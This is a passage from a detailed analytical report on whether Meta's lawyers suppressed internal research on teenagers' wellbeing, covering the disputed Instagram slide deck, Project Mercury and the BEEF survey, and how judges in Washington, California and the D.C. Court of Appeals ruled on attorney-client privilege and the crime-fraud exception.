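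Fogu was more helpful to Meta on the figures. He acknowledged that they had been removed from a slide, and according to Engadget he was surprised because nobody had ever told him to "hide data from leadership" before. But he said the executives could still get the information. According to MLex, he testified that the team put anything missing from the early slides on a later one. He also said he had permission to give the executives the data orally, and that the presentation linked to reports containing it.

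Anyone with the final deck could check whether the figures were on a later slide and whether the links led to the right reports. The spoken version is harder to verify because a conversation leaves no written record, which is also why one would expect it if Palatino had guessed correctly. The Jerusalem Post's account connects the later slide only with the 1.5 figure, so the 2.5 figure may have reached the executives another way or not at all.

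Fogu also called the presentation the "catalyst" for Teen Accounts, a set of protections, including default time limits, that Instagram launched in 2024. Meta's lawyer Moira Penza supported this with a 2023 email in which the well-being team told Mosseri and Eulenstein about a teen-protection plan that went beyond "near-term regulatory requirements".

If Fogu is right, the lawyers' edits did not stop Instagram from acting. They may still have delayed or weakened its response, but that is impossible to know without a meeting where the executives saw the original slides. The states' lawsuit may also have contributed to Teen Accounts, since they sued Meta in October 2023, three months after the chat and before Teen Accounts existed. Slothouber made a similar point about Take a Break, a feature that reminds users to stop scrolling. Instagram made it the default for teenagers only after the states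 had sued, he noted, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

Mosseri took the stand after Fogu. When Slothouber showed him the chat, he answered, "This is all news to me." He said he was not surprised that people were careful about what they brought him, but that he had never encouraged them to bring him less. He said legal review let all the relevant experts comment on a complicated issue, especially where the work raised compliance questions, and that it "makes sense" that the people preparing a document would want to be sure it was accurate. Slothouber asked whether a designer or data specialist would know better than a lawyer which data mattered to him. Mosseri agreed that a lawyer would be "a less qualified designer".

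His ignorance of the instruction does not help either side much, because he would have been unaware of it whether lawyers had kept information from him or only corrected some wording. His reported answers concern the instruction and do not settle whether he learned the two figures in 2023.

The argument that lawyers make documents more truthful by correcting drafts deserves more attention than it got in court. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the two business groups filed in support of Meta in the D.C. case, argues that an employee may present her own speculation as the company's conclusion, or use a legal term such as "negligence" loosely, and that an opponent can later treat the sentence as an admission of fault.

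This could justify changing "worried" if the team had no survey to support the word. It does not justify removing the exposure figures. Removing them would have made the deck more accurate only if they were wrong, and in that case the team should not have kept them on a later slide, linked to them or said them aloud.

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that he had heard at Meta that the team existed mainly to protect the company in upcoming lawsuits. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) quotes him as saying that "everything I saw was kind of supporting that." The claim about the team's purpose is secondhand, and his main example has little to do with lawyers. His team wanted to turn on Take a Break automatically for younger teenagers, but did not get approval because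 of the effect on what he called "core metrics", which measure how often and how long people use Meta's products. This suggests that researchers can present their case in full and still be overruled for business reasons.

Ortutay reported that the states announced their settlement the next day, when Mosseri was due to continue testifying. Gonzalez Rogers would have decided the case herself, with an advisory verdict from the jury. She had been openly skeptical when Fogu could not say how many teenagers used Instagram's safety tools, but that exchange was not about the slide deck.

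### Deleting, softening, moving and withholding

Accusations that lawyers "suppressed" research at Meta can refer to several acts: permanently deleting a record, softening the wording of a finding while leaving the data alone, moving data to a less prominent place, or keeping data from the person who has to make a decision. The four documents support some of these accusations better than others.

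None of these documents is good evidence of deletion. Kang found that earlier versions existed for every disputed text. Meta had already handed over seven versions of the MYST study and confirmed that it still had others, some in Google Vault, an archiving service. The Chamber and NetChoice add that the employees involved denied in sworn statements that they had destroyed evidence. Kang did rely on Meta's word that the older versions existed, and he noted that his reasoning would fail if they did not. The headline of Law360's *'News To Me'* refers to lawyers who "Deleted Data", but the lawyers deleted text from a slide. The main allegation that Meta erased original research material is still Jason Sattizahn's account of the interview in Germany, which involved a different product.

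Document 4 contains clear evidence of softened wording. In Documents 1 and 2, the lawyers went further and advised removing whole passages on teenagers' vulnerability, but the text stayed as it was. Those passages were part of a proposal, so cutting them would have hidden what Meta believed before the study began, without changing any result.

The chat messages show that figures were removed from a slide. Fogu's testimony is the source for the claim that they reappeared elsewhere. A figure on a later slide is still available, but an executive with half an hour for the whole deck may never reach it, and is even less likely to open a linked report. The team considered the slides the lawyers were editing to be among its strongest.

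The chat is also the best evidence that lawyers tried to keep data from a decision-maker. Palatino understood the instruction that way when she received it, and Fogu used the word "hide" in court three years later. The evidence on whether the attempt succeeded comes mostly from Fogu, who says it did not. On the public evidence, the fairest description is that lawyers tried to reduce what two executives would see in writing. The team says it found other ways to tell them.

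Document 3 concerns the redesign of a study, which fits none of these categories because it changes what a company will learn, so there may be no finding to delete, soften, move or withhold. Such a change could harm research more than any edit to a slide. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported in October 2026 that newly unredacted documents describe Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. Managers can turn down such proposals as easily as lawyers can, so it matters who refused and what reason they gave.

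Lawyers clearly did not keep all bad news out of Instagram's files. In another 2023 document that the states showed the jury, staff wrote that letting users choose whether to turn on safety tools had been "ineffective" at reducing problematic use. Staff also recorded a survey in which only 33 percent of teenagers had heard of Take a Break. A document that listed Fogu as lead author said that the company sometimes chose to ignore a regulator's demand and "accept a fine", although he testified that he did not remember writing it.

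Mosseri also said that after Haugen's leak, Instagram moved people working on sensitive research about teenagers into a single team and reduced access to their work across the company. This makes leaks less likely, but it also means fewer colleagues can notice when a finding disappears from a presentation.

### Careful writing at other companies

Lawyers elsewhere would recognize much of the advice in the Meta documents. The Chamber and NetChoice cite *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, a 2023 guide from the Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for in-house lawyers. The guide recommends, for example, that employees make clear they are giving an opinion when they write about something beyond their knowledge. Such advice affects how people phrase things, but it does not call for separate versions of a safety presentation for senior executives.

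Google is the best-documented comparison, although the evidence comes from antitrust cases, not from research on children. In 2022 the U.S. Justice Department, which was suing Google over its search business, told Judge Amit Mehta that Google's "Communicate with Care" training program taught employees to bring lawyers into sensitive business emails. Employees writing about certain contracts were supposed to address the message to a lawyer, mark it as privileged and ask the lawyer a question. The Department said the lawyers often never replied, which suggests that many of these employees did not want advice.

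Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He wrote in the opinion that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and opponents in court. He noted that Google had withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then released them after a second review. He imposed no sanctions, because they would not have changed his decision, but warned that Google might be less lucky in another case. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard a separate case about Google's advertising technology, wrote in April 2025 that the company's "misuse of the attorney-client privilege" might well deserve sanctions. She imposed none, since she had enough evidence to rule against Google without them.

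Google also lost records because its internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. The company left that choice to employees even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. In 2023, in litigation over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that this breached the duty. He later allowed jurors to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

Google's practices therefore differ from the editing of the Instagram deck. Lawyers at Instagram changed the contents of a business document, whereas copying a lawyer on an email only makes it easier to hide from an opponent. The guidance to Meta's researchers that Senator Ashley Moody described at the 2025 hearing is closer to Google's practices. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that plaintiffs' lawyers said Instagram had hats embroidered with "a/c priv",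 the usual abbreviation for attorney-client privilege, and cited them as part of a "culture of privilege abuse". It also reports that a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again. The hats may have been a joke, and the order does not establish that the claims were wrong.

Very little is public about lawyers and youth research at TikTok, Snap or YouTube. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by six school districts in the federal case, has a long chapter on each of them. The districts accuse all three of knowing about harm to students, and they accuse Snap of "willful blindness", or deliberately avoiding knowledge. These are allegations by opponents, and a company can do that without its lawyers' help. YouTube belongs to Google, so its researchers may have taken the same training as other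 Google employees, but the antitrust judges had no reason to ask whether that training affected studies of children.

The lack of evidence does not mean that lawyers at these companies behave differently. Meta's messages became public because Meta handed them over by mistake and then fought in several courts to get them back, and because former employees were willing to talk about legal review. If similar messages exist at TikTok or Snap, the companies' lawyers have probably withheld them as privileged, and an outsider would see only an entry in a privilege log.

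## How courts ruled on the same four documents

Judges in four courts ruled differently on these documents between October 2025 and August 2026. Yvonne Williams in Washington ordered Meta to hand over all four. Peter Kang and Carolyn Kuhl in California let Meta withhold them. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who could overrule Kang, later let a jury see one of them, for a different reason from Williams's. None of the judges had to decide whether Meta's lawyers suppressed research, because ruling on who may read a message doesn't require deciding what it proves.

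### The crime-fraud exception in detail

Much of the disagreement concerns the crime-fraud exception. Courts usually keep a client's illegal suggestions to a lawyer secret because the lawyer may talk the client out of them. If an executive asks whether she may shred a report and her lawyer tells her not to, the conversation normally stays privileged. It can lose that privilege if she instead asks for help with the shredding and uses the advice to do it, because the reason for secrecy no longer applies.

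The leading D.C. case is *In re Public Defender Service* (2003), which Williams quoted in the D.C. Superior Court order. Under it, a client can lose the privilege even if the plan fails, but only if the plan is under way or still to come, so a client who confesses an old fraud to a lawyer keeps the privilege. An email that proves a fraud without furthering it also stays protected, since otherwise clients could never safely tell their lawyers the truth.

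An opponent usually hasn't read the document it wants, so courts proceed in two steps. First, the opponent must persuade a judge to read the document privately. In a copyright suit against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge* described the bar for this step as "relatively low": the opponent needs facts that would let a reasonable person believe in good faith that the document may show the exception applies. Getting the document released requires stronger proof. D.C. judges require probable cause, whereas a 2007 Ninth Circuit decision that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice cite required proof that the wrongdoing was more likely than not.

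D.C.'s broader rule extends to misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", a phrase from a 1982 federal appeals decision. Hiding evidence from an opponent would clearly qualify. Williams's ruling depends on how much further the phrase extends, which is unclear.

### Washington: advice that could "obfuscate" liability

The District gave Williams three reasons to reject Meta's privilege claim, and she accepted one. She agreed that Meta's privilege log described the documents inadequately, but she did not reject the claim on that ground because she had already read the documents and the District's own motion described them as advice from Meta's lawyers. She therefore assumed that they were privileged and did not examine whether the lawyers had given legal or business advice.

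The District also argued that Meta had waived the privilege. In an October 2021 interview, Meta's head of global affairs had denied that the company commissions research and then buries it. The District said Meta could not make such statements while hiding messages that contradicted them. Williams replied that a company waives the privilege by disclosing a protected communication, for instance by revealing part of one to gain an advantage in a lawsuit, and that a general denial in an interview does not disclose one. For the same reason, she found no waiver in the researchers' depositions, because the District had not shown that the researchers described any particular advice.

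The remaining question was whether the crime-fraud exception applied. Williams noted that the federal multidistrict case was already pending when Meta's lawyers, seeking to limit the company's potential liability, told researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research. She found probable cause to believe that Meta "sought and heeded" this advice to "obfuscate its potential liability" in the federal case.

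"Obfuscate" is a vague word for a judge to rely on. Williams wrote that the conduct was a crime, a fraud or other serious misconduct, but she did not say which, or name a particular crime or fraud. She also did not discuss whether the original wording still existed. "Heeded" is doubtful too for Documents 1 and 2, since the wording discussed in them ended up unchanged.

Williams noted in a footnote that she had found only probable cause, and that whether Meta had in fact followed advice to engage in misconduct was not a question before her. Citing the order as a finding that Meta committed fraud therefore overstates it. Williams based her reasoning on the four documents and did not rule on the Senate testimony, although the District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, filed a transcript of the hearing two days after it took place, according to MLex's *DC AG says Meta whistleblower supports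 motion for finding of no privilege* (2025).

Meta asked Williams to reconsider, while Schwalb defended the ruling (Hughes, 2025, *DC judge correctly ruled Meta likely violated crime-fraud exemption, DC AG says*). On January 5, 2026, Williams refused to change it, writing that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). She also denied Meta permission to appeal immediately, because parties can rarely appeal discovery orders and Meta had not shown that producing the documents would do it real harm, according to *Judge Blocks Meta's Bid to Hide Key Documents*, an account by Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents families suing Meta. She gave Meta until January 12 to hand over the documents.

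Williams gave a new reason in her second order. As the Chamber and NetChoice quote it, she wrote that the messages, taken as true, were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud." This at least names a fraud, the one the District was suing over. But evidence of a fraud does not show that the messages helped Meta commit it, so Williams needed to explain how removing a passage from an internal document would help Meta mislead parents. She could have argued, for example, that Meta was telling the public it did not bury research, and that removing the passages made this claim harder to disprove. According to the Chamber and NetChoice, she identified no link between the messages and any public statement.

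She also declined to consider evidence that Meta submitted after she had read the documents, including statements that its lawyers had never advised the people in the chats to delete, conceal or alter research data, results or conclusions. She could have disbelieved these statements, but she did not weigh them.

### California: the earlier versions survive

A week later, on January 12, Magistrate Judge Kang ruled on the same four documents in the federal multidistrict case. He refused the plaintiffs' request to follow Williams, although he accepted the principle they relied on. In the passages that Berman quotes, Kang wrote that a California lawyer may not advise a client to destroy evidence or unlawfully alter it. He saw no reason to protect such advice, since the privilege exists to promote respect for the law.

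Kang treated the alleged wrongdoing only as spoliation, so he had to determine whether any evidence was gone. He reasoned that because Meta still had the earlier versions, anyone could find the changes by comparing texts, and nobody had destroyed evidence or altered it irreversibly. *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case, US judge* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Meta could keep the messages confidential if it produced complete versions of the documents. The plaintiffs could then use the differences in court as they saw fit.

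Kang heard more evidence than Williams did. After reading the messages, he questioned both sides and accepted sworn statements from the employees. He said the disagreement was unsurprising because D.C. courts define the exception differently from the Ninth Circuit.

Kang's reasoning also has a weakness, because judges who ask only whether the old version exists will miss failed attempts to destroy evidence. Under the D.C. rule, a client can lose the privilege even if the plan fails, and Kang himself wrote that the exception could cover advice to destroy evidence. If a lawyer tells an employee to erase a damaging paragraph for good, and neither realizes that the software has saved the old version, the advice is just as improper even though the evidence survives. This weakness may not have changed the result here, given the sworn denials and Kang's finding that the disputed messages in Document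 3 did not discuss altering any evidence.

The order that Berman quotes is almost certainly a redacted public copy of the January 12 order, although the legal database Westlaw dates it June 5, 2026. Its sentence about "irreversible or unreviewable alteration of evidence" matches, nearly word for word, one that the Chamber and NetChoice quoted from the January 12 order in a brief they filed that month. Kang also wrote that Meta might "imminently" produce the documents in D.C., which fits January 12, the day of Williams's deadline, much better than June.

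On January 15, Judge Kuhl ruled in the California coordinated case, which comprises thousands of suits. According to the Chamber and NetChoice, who quote her with approval, she held that a lawyer's advice is privileged if it concerns the direction of a client's future research, how to characterize that research, or whether to publish it. The protection holds as long as nobody destroys evidence about the research or conceals it in litigation. Kuhl had reviewed additional material from both sides and found neither. Plaintiffs could still criticize the research, its direction and Meta's decision not to publish it, but they could not ask what lawyers had said that led to those decisions.

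Of all the rulings, Kuhl's gives the most protection to the advice that could matter most to research, which is advice not to run a study. A company that follows such advice has destroyed nothing and has no results to conceal, so the advice stays secret. Her rule also covers only concealment from an opponent in court. Meta could keep a figure from the head of Instagram without breaking the rule, provided that it gives the other side the slide where the figure originally appeared.

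Kang had denied the plaintiffs' request "without prejudice", which left them free to try again, and the state attorneys general did. In an order dated May 18 and unsealed in early June, he rejected their crime-fraud argument about the slide deck but ordered Meta to produce the original version, the Daily Journal reported. In January he had ordered Meta to produce earlier versions of that deck. If the states still lacked the original in May, they had gone four months without the evidence that was supposed to make up for the secrecy of the messages.

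### The appeals court's narrow question

Meta had meanwhile asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an order telling a trial judge to correct a ruling while the case continues. Appeals courts grant these writs only in exceptional circumstances. The court refused on July 16, 2026, saying it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

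This standard is much easier for Williams to meet than the one in an ordinary appeal. An appeals judge who thinks that Williams probably misread the law, but can see a respectable argument for her reading, would vote to reverse her on the legal question in an ordinary appeal but leave the order alone on a mandamus petition. The denial therefore shows only that the court did not consider the ruling indefensible, not that it agreed with it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) describes the result similarly, though it had supported Meta and had a reason to read the decision narrowly.

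The decision still helped the District, because the appeals judges looked at the record and did not think it ruled out fraud. As quoted, they wrote about furthering a fraud and not about obfuscating liability, so they may have found Williams's January reasoning easier to defend than her October reasoning. An ordinary appeal after trial could have settled which, if either, was right, but that appeal will probably never happen because the states' settlement with Meta also resolved the District's claims.

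### Oakland: business advice from lawyers

Gonzalez Rogers considered whether the lawyers' comments were privileged, a question Williams had skipped. On August 20, 2026, when a juror's illness interrupted the states' trial against Meta, she heard arguments about Jason Sattizahn. The states wanted him to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta wanted an advance order forbidding questions about its lawyers' advice. It cited Kuhl's decision to restrict Sattizahn's testimony in Los Angeles, where he ultimately did not testify.

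He had already testified before two other juries. MLex (2026) reports that in February he told jurors in New Mexico that a company lawyer was present "at every single stage of research" and had the final word on how he did it. On August 11 he told jurors in Tennessee about the deletion in Germany. This is the one allegation that could fail even Kang's and Kuhl's tests, because it concerns destroyed material, but their rulings on the four documents did not address it. Whether a lawyer had advised the deletion would also matter, and his accounts leave that unclear.

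Gonzalez Rogers refused to give Meta a blanket order and chose instead to review each communication under the primary-purpose test. Comments about risk are hard to classify under that test because managers worry about lawsuits too. "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk," she said, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She considers a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice.

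She did not treat this rule as absolute. She held that one exhibit, which consisted entirely of a Meta lawyer's legal opinion, was protected. Elsewhere, she thought a Meta lawyer had wrongly claimed privilege and said the lawyer should "go take an ethics course". She added that good faith might save the lawyer from sanctions but could not create a privilege. Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns* also reports her criticism of an in-house lawyer's understanding of the standard.

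When Meta cited Kuhl's ruling, Gonzalez Rogers answered that California's state courts use a different standard. They consider the dominant purpose of the whole relationship between lawyer and client, whereas federal courts consider the purpose of the particular communication. An in-house lawyer whose job is mainly legal therefore gets broader protection in state court, which helps explain why the two judges treated the same witness differently.

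Gonzalez Rogers also denied the states some of what they wanted. She let Sattizahn describe specific instances of interference but not make general claims about how Meta decides which documents are privileged, noting that he had not been a senior employee. She also doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram.

She gave an example of what a witness could say even when the lawyer's advice was privileged. A researcher writes report A. In a privileged conversation, a lawyer tells the researcher to change it, and the company publishes a revised version, A1. The conversation stays secret, but the researcher can tell the jury what was in A, unless the passage itself concerned something legal.

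For Instagram's slides, A would be the deck that compared what teenagers and adults saw, and A1 would be the deck without those figures at the front. Jurors could compare the two and draw their own conclusions. Meta could answer that the figures were wrong or appeared elsewhere in the deck, but it could not easily defend the change by citing its lawyers' reasons while keeping their advice secret. The method works less well for a redesigned study such as MYST, because jurors could compare only the designs.

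Gonzalez Rogers seemed willing to let witnesses go further than this example. She observed that Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, had not said in his testimony that anyone asked him to change his research. If he could identify such changes and say that a Meta lawyer "made him do it", she said, the privilege would not cover that. Telling jurors that a lawyer ordered a change reveals part of what the lawyer said, so her comment makes sense only if the order counts as business advice.

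On August 25 she applied this view to the chat about the slides for Adam Mosseri. She found that Meta had redacted business advice and overruled Kang. Meta's lawyer Ashley Simonsen objected vigorously, according to MLex (2026).

Simonsen had a serious argument that the instruction in the chat was legal advice. David Levine, a professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that the distinction between legal and business advice has much to do with the lawyer's motivation. The stated reason for the instruction was to avoid "litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri and Max Eulenstein, and assessing that risk is a lawyer's job.

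The lawyers' work looks more like business than legal advice. At least six of them were deciding what belonged on slides for a product meeting, which is normally the product team's job. The Ninth Circuit adopted the primary-purpose test partly to stop companies from hiding business decisions by bringing in lawyers, which favors Gonzalez Rogers's reading. The question is still close, and Levine called such distinctions a "judgment call" on which reasonable people can differ. An appeals court is unlikely to review Gonzalez Rogers's decision on this question because the states settled the next day.

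The chat was one item in a larger dispute over Meta's privilege claims. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reported that in March 2026 school districts and state attorneys general said they would seek sanctions because Meta had produced more than 73,841 documents it had earlier listed as privileged, months after the deadline for gathering facts. In early September, lawyers for the personal-injury plaintiffs asked for a special master, a court-appointed outside expert, to check Meta's claims, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *In re*. Withdrawing that many claims suggests that Meta's first review withheld far too much, but it does not show whether the reviewers were careless or trying to hide something.

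### One message under each test

In the chat, Meagan Palatino wrote that her team apparently had to limit the executives' "exposure to this information", and pasted in the lawyer's instruction. The table shows how each judge's reasoning applies to that message, with the chat treated as Document 4.

| Ruling | What the judge asked | Result for the "limit" message |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, October 2025 | Is there probable cause that the advice furthered a crime, fraud or other serious misconduct? | Yes, because it could obscure Meta's liability during a lawsuit. Meta must hand it over. |
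| Williams, January 2026 | Are the messages evidence of the consumer fraud that the District alleges? | Yes. Meta must still hand it over. |
| Kang, January and May 2026 | Did anyone destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly? | No, because the earlier slides exist. Meta keeps the message secret but produces the slides. |
| Kuhl, January 2026 | Did anyone destroy evidence about the research or conceal it in litigation? | No. The message stays secret, but plaintiffs may criticize how Meta handled the research. |
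| D.C. Court of Appeals, July 2026 | Does the record clearly rule out that Meta used the advice to further a fraud? | No. Williams's order stands. |
| Gonzalez Rogers, August 2026 | Was the main purpose legal advice or business advice? | Business advice. The jury sees the message. |

Kang and Kuhl asked whether an opponent in court could still get the evidence. Palatino's message is about what two executives would see, so it easily passes their tests. Williams was concerned with liability more broadly. An executive who never sees a figure in writing can more easily deny having known it, which puts the states at a disadvantage. But a company has no general duty to create proof of what its executives know, and Williams did not explain when avoiding such proof becomes misconduct.

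### Whether the D.C. ruling threatens routine advice

Business groups told the D.C. Court of Appeals that Williams had put ordinary legal work at risk. The Chamber and NetChoice argued that her reasoning could remove protection from nearly all advice about avoiding liability, because such advice nearly always makes a company's liability harder to prove. *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defense lawyers, argues that she applied the exception without identifying an actual crime or fraud that the lawyers were hired to further.

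Their concern is reasonable. For example, during a lawsuit over a faulty brake, a company's lawyer might tell an engineer not to write "we were negligent" in emails, because the engineer does not know the legal meaning of "negligent." This advice is ordinary, but it limits the company's potential liability while a suit is pending. Williams's October order contains no clear rule that would keep this conversation privileged.

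The District's motion had made a narrower argument, accusing Meta of blocking research and telling researchers to alter it in order to "stymie law enforcement investigations". The engineer's lawyer neither blocked research nor told anyone to alter it. Under the District's theory, a court would need evidence that the company changed its research and did so to obstruct investigators. In Documents 1 and 2, the lawyers objected to the passages because government investigators could use them, which is some evidence of that purpose. The documents are weaker evidence of a change, because the wording stayed the same. If Williams had adopted the District's theory and explained how it applied to each document, the business groups would have had much less to complain about.

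The groups also warned that her January reasoning would end the privilege whenever an opponent alleged fraud. That overstates her ruling, because Williams relied on what the messages contained, not only on the District's allegations. Their argument about procedure is stronger. LCJ argues that early signs of fraud are enough only until other evidence overcomes them, so a judge has to look at the context of the messages. Williams could have read Meta's sworn statements and still ruled against the company, and reading them would have made her conclusion stronger.

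The Chamber and NetChoice expect executives to consult lawyers less and to censor what they write, a prediction that is harder to assess. They offer no data for it, and other judges don't have to follow one trial judge's order. They can reply that a company that might face a suit in D.C. cannot know which court will examine its messages, so one broad ruling could make lawyers more cautious elsewhere.

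Most of the published arguments about the D.C. ruling come from people with a stake in it. Berman, who practices law and teaches part-time at the University of Baltimore, is more detached. He agrees with Kang that there was arguably no spoliation, and adds that Rule 37(e) would not allow sanctions when the earlier versions are available. His view supports the business groups if spoliation is the only misconduct at issue, but D.C. law also covers other misconduct. Levine, commenting on the Oakland hearing rather than on Williams, liked the idea of letting witnesses describe their research without revealing legal advice, partly because it would give an appeals court less to review.

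The business groups filed their briefs months before Gonzalez Rogers ruled, but her approach may threaten routine legal advice more than Williams's does. Williams required probable cause of serious misconduct. Under Gonzalez Rogers's view, a lawyer's comments on a study in progress can lose the privilege even if they are all honest and lawful. Companies could adapt by asking lawyers for separate legal opinions, like the exhibit she protected, and leaving researchers to edit their own work.

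## Which studies were run, changed or stopped

The public record gives little support to the claim that lawyers kept Meta from studying harm to young people. No lawyer appears in the published messages about the best-known abandoned project. Meta also ran several large studies of teenagers' social media use after 2021, including one that went ahead after senior leaders had dealt with legal objections to it.

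Most of the details come from the six school districts' brief in the federal case, posted online by Lieff Cabraser (2025), a law firm for the plaintiffs. The brief quotes Meta's slides and messages in short fragments chosen to win the case.

### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta researchers designed an experiment, code-named Mercury, to measure how Facebook and Instagram affect well-being, political polarization, news reading and everyday social contact. They planned to ask a random group of users to give up both apps for a month while a comparison group carried on as normal. They would work with the survey firm Nielsen and combine questionnaires with Meta's server logs and records of phone use. The team thought its design was much better than those of outside studies.

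In the project's pilot, according to slides from September 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta then halted the project. The districts' lawyers do not give the pilot's sample size or effect size, or say whether any participant was under 18, so the pilot is evidence about Facebook users in general and only indirectly about children.

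Staff wrote at the time that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. When the brief became public, Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*, a summary of Reuters reporting.

The scientific objection is reasonable. There is no placebo for quitting Facebook, so every participant knows which group they are in. People who have read for years that Facebook makes its users miserable may expect to feel better without it, which can affect their answers. But the team could have foreseen this problem when it designed the experiment, and could have measured it, for example by asking participants beforehand how they expected to feel. Researchers run pilots partly to find such flaws, and they usually respond by fixing the main study.

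Some people at the company doubted the explanation too. Nick Clegg, the head of global affairs who denied in October 2021 that Meta buries research, asked whether the effect could really be "all due to media conditioning/perception". One employee wrote that "the nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison". Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication that carried the Reuters story, also reports that a staff member privately insisted the conclusions were valid. Another employee worried that if Meta did not publish bad results and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company that had known cigarettes were harmful.

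The quoted messages don't show who ended Mercury. The participants, none of whom is a lawyer, discuss data quality and the company's public image as reasons. Lawyers may still have been involved, because Meta would have withheld any privileged messages. But lawsuits are a less likely reason, because Meta stopped Mercury about two years before the federal multidistrict case began and a year before Frances Haugen's leak. This suggests that managers can abandon a promising study of harm without much pressure from litigation.

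The pilot result stayed in Meta's files, where the districts' lawyers found it. But Meta gave up the longer experiment, which could have shown whether the improvement lasted and whether it appeared in measures other than people's own reports.

### Meta's answers to the Senate

In December 2020, about three months after the date on the pilot slides, the company answered written questions from the U.S. Senate. Asked whether it could determine if greater use of its platform among teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression, it answered "No." It gave the same answer about anxiety. The districts accuse Meta of lying.

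Mercury alone does not prove that accusation. The senators asked about teenage girls, but the pilot compared people who quit Facebook with people who did not, and may not have included any teenagers. The districts have better evidence in other files, such as a 2019 presentation which stated that young people openly blamed Instagram for their increased anxiety and depression.

The wording of the question also matters, because the senators asked what the company was *able* to determine. In 2018 its researchers had matched survey answers from 20,000 American Facebook users with a month of those users' activity. They could have done the same with teenage girls and a standard depression questionnaire, so "No" might be a fair answer only if the senators had asked whether anyone had done this analysis.

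Lawyers often help write a company's answers to Congress, so they may have had more to do with this "No" than with the end of Mercury. The districts cite no evidence about who drafted it. In the states' case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that she made no finding on any particular statement the states considered deceptive because neither side had identified those statements. She told the states to list them before trial, and the case settled during the trial, before any verdict.

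### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran a survey called BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. According to the survey's slide deck, now public as a court exhibit, Instagram wanted a consistent picture of users' bad experiences so that staff could track progress every half year (Instagram, 2024). The survey covered 22 problems, including bullying, unwanted sexual advances and seeing someone threaten self-harm. Each user in a random sample answered questions about five of these, chosen at random, and said whether they had experienced each one in the past seven days.

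Each person was asked about only five of the 22 problems, and 51.6 percent had experienced at least one of those five. The share who had experienced any of the 22 must therefore be higher. The figure is not a measure of harm, because the 22 problems included seeing too many ads and having the app crash.

The results for particular problems are more useful. Among 13-to-15-year-olds, 27.4 percent of girls and 14.6 percent of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. Boys of that age were more likely to have been bullied (14.4 percent, against 8.6 percent of girls). Across all ages, nearly 94 percent of unwanted sexual advances came from strangers, and more than two-thirds involved direct messages. A product team could respond by limiting who can message teenagers. The age figures are less certain than the rest because the age question came at the end, and only 67.5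 percent of respondents reached it.

BEEF also tested Instagram's own safety work. The company had a holdout group of users who did not receive the changes its well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. Researchers surveyed this group and ordinary users, with samples large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported fewer encounters with disturbing violence and less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more worry about data privacy. The researchers found no significant difference in the other problems the teams had been working on. The survey was designed so that it could show the safety work had failed, which is evidence that the company was not trying to avoid bad news about it.

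Arturo Bejar, the former engineering director who worked on BEEF, says it then "hit a wall" among senior middle managers, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). Those managers had built their careers on lowering prevalence, which is roughly the share of what people view that breaks the platform's rules. Prevalence can be very low even when many users report bad experiences, because a cruel message may break no rule, and one a week is a tiny share of what a teenager sees. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between prevalence and users' reports, and said the company acted on both.

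In December 2025, state attorneys general accused Meta of promoting one type of metric about harmful experiences while suppressing another, according to MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025). This accusation is about what Meta told the public, and it could be true even if lawyers had no part in the survey. Bejar's account is about managers. He told the court in Oakland that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety, according to Ruwitch's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers noted that Bejar did not say anyone had asked him to change his research.

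### Secrecy after the 2021 leak

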